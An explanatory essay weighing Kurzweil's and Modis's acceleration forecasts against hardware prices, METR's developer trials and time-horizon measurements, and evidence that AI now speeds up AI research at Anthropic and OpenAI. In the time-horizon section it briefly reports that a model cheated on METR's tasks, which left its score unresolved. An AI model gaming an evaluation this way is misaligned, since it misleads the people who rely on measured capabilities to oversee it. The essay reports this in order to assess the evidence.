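Modis expects the acceleration to end. He assumes that his milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the amount of change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. Under these assumptions, if a century passes after one milestone and fifty years after the next, the second brought twice as much change.

In 2012 he fitted two curves to these amounts of change. An exponential curve predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022. The other curve, the growth rate of an S-curve, rises to a peak and then falls. It predicted the next milestones for 2033, 2078 and 2146. Modis (2020), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, observed that the first three milestones on the exponential schedule had not appeared.

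The next milestone came sooner than he expected, however. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counts AI as a milestone and dates it to 2023, 14 years after the exponential forecast but 10 years before the S-curve forecast. AI came 28 years after the internet, which came 46 years after the milestone before it, so by his own dates the intervals were still shrinking. Modis now expects another milestone around 2050 and believes that change is close to its peak. His new curve fits well, but he fitted it to only 13 points, and a different opinion about what counts as a milestone is enough to move one of them.

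Modis also argues more generally that every exponential in nature turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil accepts this for a single technology but expects a new technology to take over each time. Modis replies that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. One of his best examples was American oil production, whose running total had followed an S-curve closely since 1859. But drillers then learned to extract oil from shale, the kind of new method Kurzweil's argument depends on, and annual output rose to new records. Modis is surely right that growth ends eventually, but the early part of a curve is a poor guide to when. He himself put the uncertainty in the ceiling for world population at up to 75 percent.

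### Kurzweil's computing curve and real hardware

Computer prices are better evidence because measuring a machine's speed and price doesn't require judging how important it is. The table compares Kurzweil's 2001 formula with hardware that people could buy.

| Hardware | Precision | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's curve | Hardware relative to curve | Year the curve reaches this level |
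|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeForce GTX 280 (2008) | 32-bit | 5 × 10^11 | 3.2 × 10^11 | 1.6 times | 2009 |
| Radeon RX 7900 XTX (2022) | 32-bit | 5 × 10^13 | 5.0 × 10^15 | 1/100 | 2016 |
| AI chips bought in late 2025 | 16-bit | 8.8 × 10^13 | 5.0 × 10^16 | 1/570 | 2016 |

The figures for the two graphics processors come from Ponce's *A Dollar Buys Far More AI Computation Than a Decade Ago* and are in 2024 dollars. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate for all the AI chips customers bought in a quarter. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. The table counts a calculation with 16-bit numbers as 16 bit-operations. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) explains that such figures usually give a chip's theoretical peak speed and leave out the cost of electricity and cooling.

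Hardware was slightly ahead of the curve in 2008, about six years behind it in 2022 and about nine years behind it by the end of 2025. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would change these results by less than a year. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports a similar gap using Kurzweil's own data, which were two orders of magnitude below his forecast in 2023.

The table's figures would not fit Kurzweil's curve even if they counted the kind of calculation he used. From 2000 onwards, he counted neural-network calculations, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper. Multiplying the figures by 100 would put the 2022 processor back on the curve, but it would also put the 2008 processor at 160 times the curve. In either unit, performance per dollar rose about 100-fold between those two processors, while the curve rose 16,000-fold. Even when counted in 4-bit calculations, which are very coarse,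 the chips of 2025 are at about 1/140 of the curve.

*Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* supports Kurzweil's view. It adds a 2023 graphics processor to the original chart and finds that the trend has continued "essentially unabated" since 1900. That describes the long rise fairly, but the chart covers more than twenty powers of ten, so a hundredfold shortfall is easy to overlook.

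### Are the doubling times getting shorter?

On Kurzweil's curve, the doubling time falls from 14 months in 2000 to 11 months in 2023. Measured doubling times have gone the other way:

- In the 1980s and 1990s, computing per dollar rose about tenfold every four years, according to figures collected by AI Impacts. That is a doubling every 14 months.
- Between 2008 and 2022, the two graphics processors in the table imply a doubling about every 25 months. A larger set of 470 graphics processors gives about 30 months.
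- From 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI finds that AI chips improved by 49 percent a year, a doubling every 21 months. Its range of 36 to 66 percent a year corresponds to between 27 and 16 months.

The doubling time is therefore longer than it was in the 1990s, when it was 14 months. It may have shortened again recently, but the last estimate uses a different unit and has a wide margin of error. Even its shortest figure is longer than 14 months.

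Modis gave a reason to expect this in his 2006 review. Price-performance is performance divided by price, and he thought each followed its own S-curve. Their ratio can grow as a double exponential for a while, but that growth isn't guaranteed to last. When prices stop falling, the ratio can grow only as fast as performance does.

### Moore's law and what came after it

Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019. Whether he was right depends on which version of the law he meant. Tsu-Jae King Liu, dean of engineering at the University of California, Berkeley, and a member of Intel's board, told Becker that the cost of a transistor has gone up in the most recent generations of chips. By that measure, the law has stopped, but the number of transistors in the most advanced systems still doubles about every two years, and she expects this to continue until the end of the decade.

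Kurzweil was also partly right about the next step. As he expected, manufacturers now stack layers of transistors, and whole chips, on top of one another. But Liu doesn't expect the number of transistors in a given volume to keep growing exponentially. Becker adds that if transistors can't get much smaller, exponential growth would soon require chips to get exponentially taller. Carbon nanotubes, which Kurzweil favoured, have not replaced silicon in the chips that run AI.

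Much of the recent progress came from switching to more specialized chips. *Moores law over 125 years* (2023), an investor's update of Kurzweil's chart, describes how the lead passed from general-purpose processors to graphics processors, and then to chips designed for neural networks. All of these are integrated circuits, so they belong to Kurzweil's fifth paradigm, not the sixth he predicted. They still support his broader point that engineers find new ways to improve computing when progress on an old one slows.

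### Spending and algorithms

AI developers can do more each year because computing has become cheaper, they have spent more money, and they have found algorithms that need less computing. Spending and algorithmic efficiency have both grown faster than hardware has improved.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading AI models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If hardware improves by about 40 percent a year, as it did between the two graphics processors, the remaining growth, roughly threefold a year, has to come from buying more chips and using them for longer. Over ten years, 40 percent annual growth multiplies computing power by 29, while 4.5-fold annual growth multiplies it by more than three million.

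Progress in algorithms is harder to measure because the gain depends on the task. One common method is to track how much computing a model needs to reach a fixed test score. *Compute & Hardware*, a compilation of such figures, reports that for a standard image recognition test this amount halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a reduction of about 10,000-fold. Hardware that doubles in performance per dollar every 25 months improves only about 28-fold in ten years.

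Cheaper computing has attracted enormous investment, as Kurzweil predicted. But that investment has not made prices fall faster and faster, as it does in his equations. So far it has mainly paid for more chips, and price-performance still improves more slowly than it did in the 1990s.

Growth from spending also has a nearer limit. *Compute & Hardware* puts the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at $100 million. If the cost of the largest training run tripled every year after that, it would reach $1 trillion in a little over eight years. Progress in algorithms doesn't have this limit, but it is uncertain how long it can continue at the same rate.

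### The law without the upward bend

The record of computing supports an exponential law. Computing per dollar has been growing for more than a century, through several changes of method. But the record since 2000 does not support the double exponential, and the milestone chart depends too much on the choice of events to be evidence of acceleration in general.

Without the double exponential, Kurzweil's dates move much later. If the AI chips of late 2025 keep improving by 49 percent a year, $1,000 will not buy 10^17 calculations per second until around 2043, about a decade later than in AI Impacts' reconstruction of his 2005 book. By the end of 2045, $1,000 would buy about 2.5 × 10^17, but the book's calculation requires 10^26. *Halfway to the Singularity* forecasts even less, probably between 10^15 and 10^16.

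Meeting the easier definition of the Singularity in his 2024 book would also cost more. The computing power of a million brains would cost about $400,000 in 2045, compared with about $2,000 by his own figures.

Developers could build human-level AI before $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing, because they can spend billions of dollars on one system and improve its algorithms at the same time. Kurzweil's date of 2029 could therefore turn out to be right even though hardware prices have fallen more slowly than the projection he used to support it.

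## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The price of computing is falling more slowly than Kurzweil projected, but developers keep finding better algorithms, and AI systems now do part of that work. Ord's broad use of "recursive self-improvement" covers this, since he includes cases where people still do almost all the research and cases where the gains soon stop. It is much harder to tell whether the feedback is strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion, partly because people often confuse four quantities: the share of code that AI writes, the speed-up on a single task, the speed-up of a whole research programme, and the rise in the rate of AI progress.

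### From faster coding to faster progress

Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code, and AI takes over all of it and finishes instantly. The researchers get only twice as much done, because the other half of their work still takes as long as before. If progress in algorithms depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, doubling the labour makes that progress √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. If half of all AI progress comes from algorithms and the rest from growth in computing power, AI as a whole improves only about 1.2 times as fast.

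Even this would not be an explosion if the rate then stayed at 1.2. In an explosion, each generation of AI speeds up work on the next, so the rate keeps climbing. A rise in the rate of progress would therefore have to continue over several generations to be evidence of an explosion.

### How much code AI writes

At Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude writes much of that code, and the engineers direct and review its work. According to Anthropic, output began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. AI may also write more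 lines than a person would for the same result.

AI's share was much smaller among programmers in general. Early in 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4 percent of the changes that developers recorded on GitHub, the main site for sharing code.

### Controlled trials

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, has run two randomised trials to measure how AI affects the time developers take on single tasks. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. In the first trial, in early 2025, AI made the developers slower, although they believed it had helped. The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026).

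| Trial | Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | Original group | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the original group | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025 | 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taking 18 percent less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both of the newer intervals include zero, so on their own they don't establish that AI helped.

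The second trial probably underestimates the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour also made recruitment harder. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The trials involved open-source programmers, who may benefit more or less than researchers at an AI company.

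### Time horizons

METR's best-known measurement compares AI models with people on tasks of different lengths. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a person, at which the model should succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model can work alone.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and the agent's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people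 between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, but every 130.8 days since 2023. Those rates multiply the horizon by 3.6 and 6.9 a year, respectively. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, with a doubling time of four months.

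The change in pace since 2023 is a sign of acceleration, but a constant doubling time of four months is not, however impressive the growth. The measurements also have several weaknesses:

- **Too few long tasks.** Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite that METR used until the November update take people 16 hours or more, so METR warned that longer horizons were unreliable.
- **Cheating.** In June 2026, METR could not settle on a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. As Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports, its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours without the runs in which it cheated, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.
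- **Uncertain human times.** ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed attempts and differences between people. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- **Tidy tasks.** The tasks come with clear instructions, and a computer can check the results. Agents do worse on messier work, and worse again when people judge the whole result.

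The trend is therefore more reliable than the horizon of any particular model, and neither measures how much faster a laboratory's research goes.

### What agents can do alone

OpenAI tests its agents on the kind of work its own researchers do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November 2026, without human help, the agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the process of running a trained model.

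A success rate of 46 percent suggests a 50 percent horizon of roughly three hours on OpenAI's real work, but METR's measurements had reached 16 hours by May. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) makes a similar comparison at an 80 percent success rate and finds that the horizons forecasters infer from METR's trend are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes internally, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap is expected, because METR's tasks require no background knowledge. A job that takes an experienced employee two hours might take one of METR's contractors much longer. But a fixed difference like this would not affect growth, and Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

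METR has also tested agents on work that depends on judgement. In one experiment, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Similarly, Kapoor and colleagues' expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents wrote.

Some experiments in which a model trains itself have been more successful. In *Absolute Zero*, a model writes reasoning problems, checks its answers by running code, and learns from the results. *R-Zero* alternates between training a "challenger" that sets problems and a "solver" that answers them. Both systems improve without people supplying each problem, but people designed their training procedures. For full recursive self-improvement, the systems would have to improve those procedures too, then use the better versions to find the next improvement.

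### How much faster whole research programmes go

Nobody can run a laboratory twice, with and without AI, so estimates for whole programmes depend on models or on asking people. METR (2026) started from Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. Let M be the increase in code output and β the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. In a standard economic formula,

researcher speed-up = M^β

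With M = 8 and β = 0.5, researchers get about 2.8 times as much done. METR found a speed-up of more than 2 in every model it tried, even if AI helps only with code. However, these estimates assume that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which Anthropic itself doubts. If useful code increased only fourfold, the same formula gives a speed-up of 2. It also gives 2 for an eightfold increase if researchers had spent only a third of their time coding.

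People's own estimates fall in a similar range. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents' median estimate was that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question was asked. They estimated that it made them 3 times as fast. They thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time METR's first trial measured a slowdown. The trial involved different people and measured time, not value, but it is a reason to distrust such memories. METR (2026) also criticised Anthropic for using a staff survey in its February risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse and people find it difficult to estimate these effects accurately.

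Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the rate of progress. Ajeya Cotra is a researcher at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. The calculation asks how much faster researchers must be working if AI as a whole improves twice as fast:

1. AI progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If each supplied half of it before, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms supplied two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
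2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour over time. Cotra's best guess is that researchers now need to be about 10 times as fast.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. But reversing the calculation and starting from METR's figure of 2.8 implies that algorithms improve about 1.7 times as fast and AI as a whole only about 1.3 times as fast. The estimates of 2.8 and 10 can both be right only if AI now helps researchers a great deal with work other than coding, or if its help grew very quickly after the spring.

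### Has progress itself accelerated?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably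 improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

METR's analysts guess that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though they say other causes probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors.

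Including models from every developer lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic underestimated its older models, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the publicly available models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise the same rate as before. Adding Anthropic's unreleased models makes this harder to believe. Anthropic's own estimates also rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 in the document that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in the one for a later Haiku model.

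Epoch AI has tested for acceleration across the industry. Three of its four measures (the capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematical ability) improved faster than a single straight trend from 2023 would predict. The best explanation was the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They brought a sudden jump in ability and have since improved two to three times as fast as other models.

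Together, these measurements make it likely that progress has accelerated. But one year's rise in the rate can't show whether the rate will keep rising. The evidence that AI caused most of the rise is also much weaker than the evidence that the rise happened.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

More computing power could produce the same acceleration. Developers have been buying more chips every year, and a model that trains for longer usually scores better even without new ideas. Another possible cause is reinforcement learning, which companies use to train reasoning models by rewarding correct answers. It took up only a small part of the computing budget at first, so developers could expand it much faster than their total computing power until it made up a large share. METR's baseline already includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival can't explain the whole rise in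 2026, though the later expansion of their training might explain part of it.

Tom Davidson of Forethought treats how soon AI will automate its own research and whether an explosion will then follow as separate questions. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three links:

- **From better AI to more research labour.** Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in the models seems to have added a great deal of labour.
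- **From more labour to more research.** Extra labour has roughly doubled the speed without running into a shortage of computing power for experiments. This counts against economists who expected a severe bottleneck immediately, but a shortage could still come later.
- **From more research to better AI.** Some of the recent progress came from discoveries, such as reinforcement learning, that gave more improvement for the same effort. That is mild evidence that this link is stronger too.

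He concludes that AI will probably automate its own research sooner than he had thought, and that an explosion is moderately more likely but "far from inevitable". He also argues that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration must instead raise their estimate of the third link. This would be right if computing power had kept growing at its old rate, but if it grew faster, progress could speed up without any link being stronger than he believed.

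Another objection is that the gains are mostly in work that computers can check. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can tell whether an answer is right, as in mathematics and coding. METR's estimate for Anthropic covers only well-specified tasks. Choosing a research direction is harder to check, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

The objection is weaker for AI research than for most other subjects. A better training method eventually raises test scores, so a computer can check the result even if nobody can easily judge the idea in advance. But each check uses scarce computing power, so people will remain the bottleneck if agents are bad at choosing which ideas to test.

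### What the laboratories plan

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The achievement is more modest than it may sound, because the agents working alone completed fewer than half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks.

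OpenAI wants the automated researcher to work under human supervision and hopes it will also help make AI safer. People still set the company's research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI says these benefits do not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid self-improvement, and that the decision depends on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices".

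Anthropic meets its formal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In the documents for its sale of shares, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. In a public document in August, the company had said that the speed-up was significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of that document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but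 considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down in September, citing AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern. Some outside forecasters expect full automation well before OpenAI's date. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's internal figures and expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His forecast assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones, which is doubtful if most of them require judgement.

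### What to expect by late 2028

A continuing explosion and a fading one would differ most clearly in the rate of progress. The table starts from METR's estimate of 1.9 for the past year. In the continuing explosion, the rate rises by the same factor every year, while in the fading one, half of the extra speed disappears each year. The last column shows total progress, measured in years at the pace of 2024 and 2025.

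| | Rate to late 2027 | Rate to late 2028 | Progress over the two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing explosion | 3.6 | 6.9 | 10.5 years |
| Constant speed-up | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 years |
| Fading explosion | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.7 years |

METR's current confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so a measurement of similar precision in late 2027 could probably distinguish an explosion from a fading speed-up. Distinguishing a constant speed-up from a fading one might take until late 2028.

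Time horizons would be less useful, because even without an explosion they may become too long to measure. A 16-hour horizon that doubled every 130.8 days would grow 48-fold in two years, to more than four months of full-time work. In an explosion, the doubling time would shrink, and if each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon would grow about 200-fold in the same two years.

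If the explosion continues, it should also appear in several companies' models, and the time between generations should shrink. Agents would have to get much better at judgement, so METR's researchers should start to find some of the tests that agents design useful. Progress should keep accelerating even when a company's computing power grows no faster than before.

Even if the explosion is fading, laboratories may still use more agents, write more code and run more experiments every year, because under Cotra's third step it takes more and more labour to keep up the same pace once the easy discoveries are gone. OpenAI might have its automated researcher by March 2028 while its models improve no faster than they do now.

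## Will AI surpass human intelligence by the 2030s?

An automated AI researcher, which OpenAI hopes to build by March 2028, is one of several things that could count as AI surpassing people. Kurzweil uses the Turing test, which checks only whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses two other tests. A "superhuman AI researcher" exists once an AI company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A "top-expert-dominating AI" is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

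AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, uses a still broader test. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. It also asks about the "full automation of labor", when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

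These answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that could do every task could do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains the later date by saying that full automation also requires businesses to deploy the machines, but AI Impacts' definition requires only that people could build them. The change of wording therefore seems to have moved the date by 69 years, more than the 18 years between Kurzweil's 2029 and the researchers' 2047.

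### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI has made its most striking progress in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes below a given number can differ from a standard estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that instead of an ordinary paper, Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

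The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Several independent checking programs then verified the proof.

A person still played a large part. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. OpenAI had already released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids, in September. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with answers a computer can check, the best score rose from 2 percent in late 2024 to 94 percent by September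 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the top AI systems' scores on this forecasting benchmark are now statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024. The institute has to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with AI forecasts on later questions, and that adjustment becomes less reliable every month.

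AI does not yet pass the broader tests. Working alone, OpenAI's agents still fail more than half of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks. In the first trials by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, reviewers rejected the papers that agents wrote. No system can do all white-collar work, let alone every physical job.

AI's remaining weaknesses are mostly in open-ended work. Epoch AI notes that the tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, are very "clean", with quick feedback and few things happening at once, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code. No program can check in advance which research project is worth choosing, whereas the proof checker Lean could verify the Riemann proof even though nobody had read all of it.

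### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

The Turing test is the only one of these tests with a formal bet on it. In *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates by text, for two hours per candidate. One candidate is a computer and the other three are people, and all of them try to seem as human as possible. One trial takes 24 hours of interviews, and a session has at least three trials. To pass, the computer has to meet two conditions:

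- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges also rank the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three people.

Even a computer that talked exactly like a person would fail the second condition in about 44 percent of trials, assuming that judges who couldn't tell the candidates apart would rank them at random. The rules don't specify how to combine the results of several trials, so a committee of three, with one member from each side, may have to decide.

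Language models passed Turing tests in 2025, but their conversations with the judges lasted only minutes. In two hours, a judge can return to an earlier answer, teach the candidate a new game, or see whether its personality stays the same. The bet also excludes judges who use machine intelligence to extend their own, so they can't ask another AI to help them spot the computer.

Kurzweil's bet is still open. He can call for a test session early if he raises the money, and otherwise the last one takes place in 2029. In October 2025, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus gave him an 85 percent chance of winning, in response to Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). A win would show only that a machine can imitate a person for two hours, and that machine could still be unable to do longer work, such as running a two-month research project.

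### Kurzweil's record

Kurzweil has often defended his dates by citing his earlier predictions. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his 1999 book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 of them entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. In an interview with Fortune (2017), he said that 86 percent had been correct, which combines the first two groups. When asked for a failed prediction, he named self-driving cars by 2009.

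IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* notes that Kurzweil's ventures, including nine-day executive courses at $15,000, depend on the credibility of his vision, which is a good reason to look for a more independent assessment of his predictions. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher dissatisfied with the ratings available online, organised one and published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil*. He divided the same book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements, which nine volunteers rated on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, rated them separately.

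In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019. Thirty-four volunteers gave 3,078 ratings of 105 statements.

| Who judged | Year predicted | Right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

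Half of the ratings for the 2019 predictions were "false", the lowest grade. The volunteers unanimously rejected five predictions, all about virtual reality or three-dimensional calls, such as a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. They gave high marks to the prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption and still worry about a database recording their every move.

Some of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers' comes from how the predictions were counted. Kurzweil found 147 predictions, while Armstrong found 172. Splitting a passage into more predictions can change the score. For example, Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so one failed forecast counted as a failure and a success. Splitting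 can also lower his score, because one wrong idea may make several dependent statements false.

The two sides also understood words differently. Kurzweil seemed to count a processor with several cores as several computers, and to call a product "common" once it was on sale. Readers of Armstrong's results suggested that volunteers might not know about the newest products, and that Kurzweil might overestimate how widespread those products were.

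The volunteers had less at stake, so their figures are more credible, but a percentage alone can't show how good a forecaster Kurzweil is. Someone who predicts many obvious things will score well, and nobody asked other experts in 1999 to make equally specific predictions for comparison. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing his own predictions.

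Some readers thought Kurzweil's predictions were coming true about ten years late, and others thought events were taking twice as long as he expected. Counting from 1999, the first correction would move his date for human-level AI from 2029 to 2039, and the second would move it to 2059. However, one reader noticed that his worst mistakes were about hardware and biology, while his predictions about software, such as speech recognition and machine translation, did much better. A correction based on all his predictions may therefore be too large for AI.

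### What forecasters expect now

When Kurzweil first gave the date of 2029, it was far earlier than most experts expected. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90 percent chance by 2075. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the date for even odds was 2060, and a year later it was 2047. The 2023 respondents also gave a 10 percent chance by 2027. These answers are now outdated because they predate the models that work as agents.

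Researchers also disagree about what would follow. *AI Researchers’ Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is based on interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities. The interviewees disagreed about whether recursive improvement is possible, how soon it might come and how dangerous it would be.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a newer survey, from April and May. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the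 median date is 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039. Multiplying the two probabilities gives an overall chance of roughly 20 percent by 2039. Superforecasters gave a median of 2047.

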